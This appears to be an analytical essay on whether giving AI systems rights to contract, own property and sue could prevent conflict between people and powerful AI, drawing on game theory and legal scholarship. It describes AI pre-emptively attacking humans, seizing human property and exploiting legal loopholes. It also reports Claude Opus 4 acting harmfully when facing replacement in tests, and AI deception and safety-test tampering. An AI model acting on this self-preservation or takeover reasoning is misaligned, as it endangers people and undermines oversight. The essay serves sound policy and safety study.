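Law often protects people who have little leverage. A bank may not need any one pensioner, but it can't refuse to return her savings, because a court would order it to pay and the state is stronger than the bank. People who had lost their leverage over AI might hope for similar protection, but they would need a law that still protected them when AI systems were stronger than the people who wrote it.

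### Why each side might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Goldstein has also argued that shifts in power could lead to war between people and AI.

The proposal concerns AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are too powerful for people to be sure of controlling them. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. If it shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the authorities would take the owner's side. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable people first, and people can foresee that it has this reason.

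Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which an attack is any attempt to disable the other side for good:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result.

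Simpler legal remedies don't help much. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue.

A right not to be deleted would work only if there were enough to divide between people and the AI. To make the AI submit, people would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both are possible if people have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. Even with 5,000, people would gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AI would have little reason to trust it.

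### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Ordinary contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each completed deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't extract better terms by threatening to damage it.

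These rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to a side that is about to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

They cite several studies that link trade with peace. In one, Saumitra Jha (2013) found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports. Muslim merchants there had offered overseas connections that Hindus couldn't easily copy or seize. AI systems may be able to copy much of what people offer, so people may not have the same protection. But the towns remained more peaceful long after European companies had taken over the trade, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that created them. However, the two groups were much closer in strength than people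 and a very capable AI would be.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain the most powerful AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking them. But like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable to AI for a long time, unless people and AI compete for something scarce, such as energy.

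### When future trade is worth too little

The count of 1,667 deals ignores discounting, which means valuing a later gain less than the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is slight. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 values a gain next year at 95 per cent of the same gain now, and a gain in two years at about 90 per cent. If trade with people brings it 1 a year for ever, all future trade is worth

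0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

Trade would therefore have to bring the AI about 263 a year, or 88 deals, to outweigh a gain of 5,000 from attacking. A few deals a year would never be worth enough, however long the trade continued.

Suppose the AI could make a one-time gain of 10 by breaking its agreement with people, which would end trade. It keeps the agreement because future trade is worth 19. If it later learns to do most of the work itself and trade brings only 0.2 a year, future trade is worth 3.8, and the AI does better by breaking the agreement.

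The agreement lasts as long as the yearly gain stays above about 0.53. If the gain starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each year, it falls below that level after seven years. Both sides can foresee this, so the commitment problem returns well before then. For the same reason, the peaceful outcome in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on trade having no fixed end date.

Courts could make the agreement last longer by punishing a breach. With a penalty of 7, the AI would gain only 3 by breaking the agreement, so it would comply even when future trade was worth 3.8. This works only if someone is still able to impose the penalty.

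### Would rights weaken people or blur responsibility?

An AI that owns property could become stronger by buying computing power, paying lobbyists, or buying robots to replace the people it depends on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but think rights would reduce the overall risk. In their model, a threatening AI without rights will fight anyway, so rights can't make a conflict more likely. At worst, rights delay the conflict until the AI is stronger.

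This argument relies heavily on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. Suppose people would lose 50 in a conflict now, but 80 in a later one against a richer AI. If conflict were certain without rights, granting them would reduce the expected loss if they cut the chance of conflict to below 62.5 per cent. But if developers could control the AI well enough to keep that chance at 10 per cent without rights, granting them would have to cut it to below 6.25 per cent, and might instead raise it by making the AI richer. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting position might not be a prisoner's dilemma.

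They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or permission to trade if it improved itself without human oversight, or invested in weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. These penalties can deter an AI only if it has something to lose, which is one of the reasons they propose granting rights. They would not grant AI systems broad rights to privacy, self-improvement or unsupervised copying. One possible duty would forbid AI systems from getting better at valuable tasks that people still do best. That would preserve some human leverage, but it would cost about as much as reserving jobs for people.

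Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting AI systems rights too early is fairly safe, because people would unite against systems that did something terrifying, and the rights would probably not stop people from acting. But if people would drop the rights in an emergency, an AI has less reason to rely on them.

Rights could also make it unclear who is responsible for harm. Suppose a developer sets up an AI as an independent trader with 1 million of its own, and the AI causes 100 million in damage. If only the AI is liable, 99 million of the damage goes uncompensated and the developer pays nothing. Salib and Goldstein reply that laws aimed only at people will fail once AI systems act without human oversight, and that governments could then regulate the AI systems directly.

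That is a good answer for an AI that nobody controls, but not for a developer who uses an AI to avoid liability. Legislators could keep the developer liable as well, or require the AI to carry insurance, as drivers must. But a developer who had to pay for the AI's mistakes would want to control it, and the AI would then have less freedom to make its own deals.

### Deposits, and terms set in advance

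A party can make a promise more believable by handing over something it would lose by breaking the promise. Rulers once exchanged hostages for this purpose. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that companies do something similar when they make investments that would lose their value if the relationship ended. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it.

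In the trading example, an AI that gained only 0.2 a year from trade could give people a deposit it valued at 7. It would then lose 10.8 and gain 10 by breaking the agreement. Specialised AI chips might make a good deposit, because people could manage without them if essential services had working fallbacks. Salib and Goldstein suggest a related deterrent, an emergency system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips if an AI attacked.

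But a deposit is itself a form of leverage, and like any fixed penalty, it deters the AI less as the AI has more to gain by breaking the agreement. An AI strong enough to take everything else could probably take back its deposit too.

Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition to more independent AI, because the terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. In the earlier hypothetical case, the transition raised yearly output from 100 units to 300 but cut the amount people received from 60 to 35, because they bargained afterwards. If they had bargained beforehand, they could have refused anything below 60, and an even split of the extra 200 units would have given them 160 and the AI 140.

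The AI would later gain 125 a year by returning to the terms it could otherwise get, so the agreement would have to be impossible for it to escape. Mohseni warns that an AI may eventually outthink whatever enforces the agreement. The agreement would also have to bind later AI systems, because a promise from today's model doesn't commit its replacement. People could put the terms into things that later systems would inherit, such as chip licences or property records.

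### What developers have promised AI systems

Developers have already made some promises to AI systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it didn't promise to act on them.

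One of its reasons was safety, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to retiring models. The company developed a standard process and published a pilot support page. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users as an exception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

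The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, saying it went further than anything at other AI companies. The promise is believable largely because it costs little to keep, and Anthropic calls it a small, low-cost step. But a model can't sue if the company breaks it. The promise also differs from the contracts Salib and Goldstein have in mind because the models don't have to do anything in return.

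Researchers have also tested whether a model responds to an offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They wanted to see whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving them if it had a chance to object to tasks. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering Claude the chance to take an objection to Fish.

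The result suggests that giving a model a legitimate way to object can change its behaviour, but it does not suggest that people can buy a model's cooperation. The evidence comes from a single model that Anthropic has since retired. An AI with stronger goals of its own might care more about payment.

Such an AI might also doubt that people would keep their side of a deal. Researchers often place models in invented situations without telling them, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AI systems are badly placed to judge what is true because people control them. Transformer describes a proposal for developers to mark real offers with a trustworthy "honest" tag. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify.

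Deals that are carried out quickly avoid the problem of lost leverage but don't solve it, because people need to know whether an AI will keep its word years later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* limits its proposal to AI systems with little chance of taking over, so it applies only while people are still the stronger side.

Deals in this period could still be useful, for instance if an AI admitted to tampering with a safety test. But Transformer points out that rewarding evidence of past scheming could encourage an AI to scheme and save the evidence to sell. Salib told Transformer that confessing could also be a bad bargain for the AI, because its developers might then modify it or decide not to release it.

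### A law that AI systems need among themselves

People can protect themselves through trade only while they have something to sell. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that law could protect them after that. He compared people living among vastly more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees can live among locals who don't want their skills, as long as the locals respect their property. If AI systems settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

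Hanson's later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep peace between people who look and act differently. The parties only need to be similar enough to use these methods.

This protection is strongest if robbing people would make the law less reliable for everyone. Suppose 100 AI systems each own property worth 100, and people own 50 in total. If the AI systems seized people's property and split it equally, each would gain 0.5. But if the seizure made each AI 1 percentage point more likely to lose its own property later, each would expect to lose 1, so they would do better to leave people alone. If everyone understood that only people's property would be seized, the risk might rise by just 0.1 points. Each AI would then expect to lose only 0.1, so it would be better off taking part in the seizure.

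Human legal systems have often made such exceptions. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their property. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, but this wider loss of trust didn't save the victims. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a similar worry, that powerful AI systems would take people's property whenever that was to the systems' advantage. It nevertheless comes to agree partly with Hanson.

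Even AI systems that respected property rights could outbid people for land or persuade them to accept bad deals. Most American states let children cancel most of their contracts. People dealing with much more capable AI systems might need similar protection, but they would need influence over the law to get it.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that the law would also have to prevent any one party from concentrating power. If a single AI dominated all the others, it wouldn't need a law to keep the peace with them.

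### Who would enforce the law?

Once people have no leverage, something else has to enforce the laws that protect them. Mohseni argues that the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. On this view, law can't replace alignment, because it works only if the enforcer is aligned.

A possible reply, based on Hanson's argument, is that an AI might enforce the law to protect its own property and avoid punishment by other AI systems for making exceptions. It wouldn't have to care about people, just as a police officer can protect someone she dislikes. In Mohseni's earlier example, people needed to be able to destroy more than a quarter of a fully independent AI's output. Other AI systems could impose that loss for them.

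But the same AI systems could enforce a law that left people out, and they would then have people's property to divide among themselves. Which law they settled on might depend on which one they were already using. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that law can help competing parties coordinate on a peaceful outcome. This is a good reason to write people's rights into the laws that AI systems will use with each other, and to make those rights hard to separate from the rest of the law, for example by recording the property of people and AI systems in one register.

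Whoever controls the law could still change it. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contract rights become worthless, because governments would lose the benefits of trade. If AI systems controlled legislation, people would be in the companies' position, but with much less to offer. The law might then fail to protect people even if the AI systems always obeyed it, because they could also rewrite it.

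Law might still help if it made alignment easier. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors to train AI systems to want to obey the law. Laws are written down, and courts have long experience deciding whether someone has broken them, whereas there is no agreed test of whether an AI cares about people.

Another reader of Hanson's post asked why developers who could make an AI value obedience to the law wouldn't give it other good values as well. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* likewise argues that AI systems that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than ones that only traded with them. If developers could instill only obedience to the law, an AI whose goals conflicted with people's would have a reason to look for loopholes, as companies do in tax law, and a more capable AI would probably find more.
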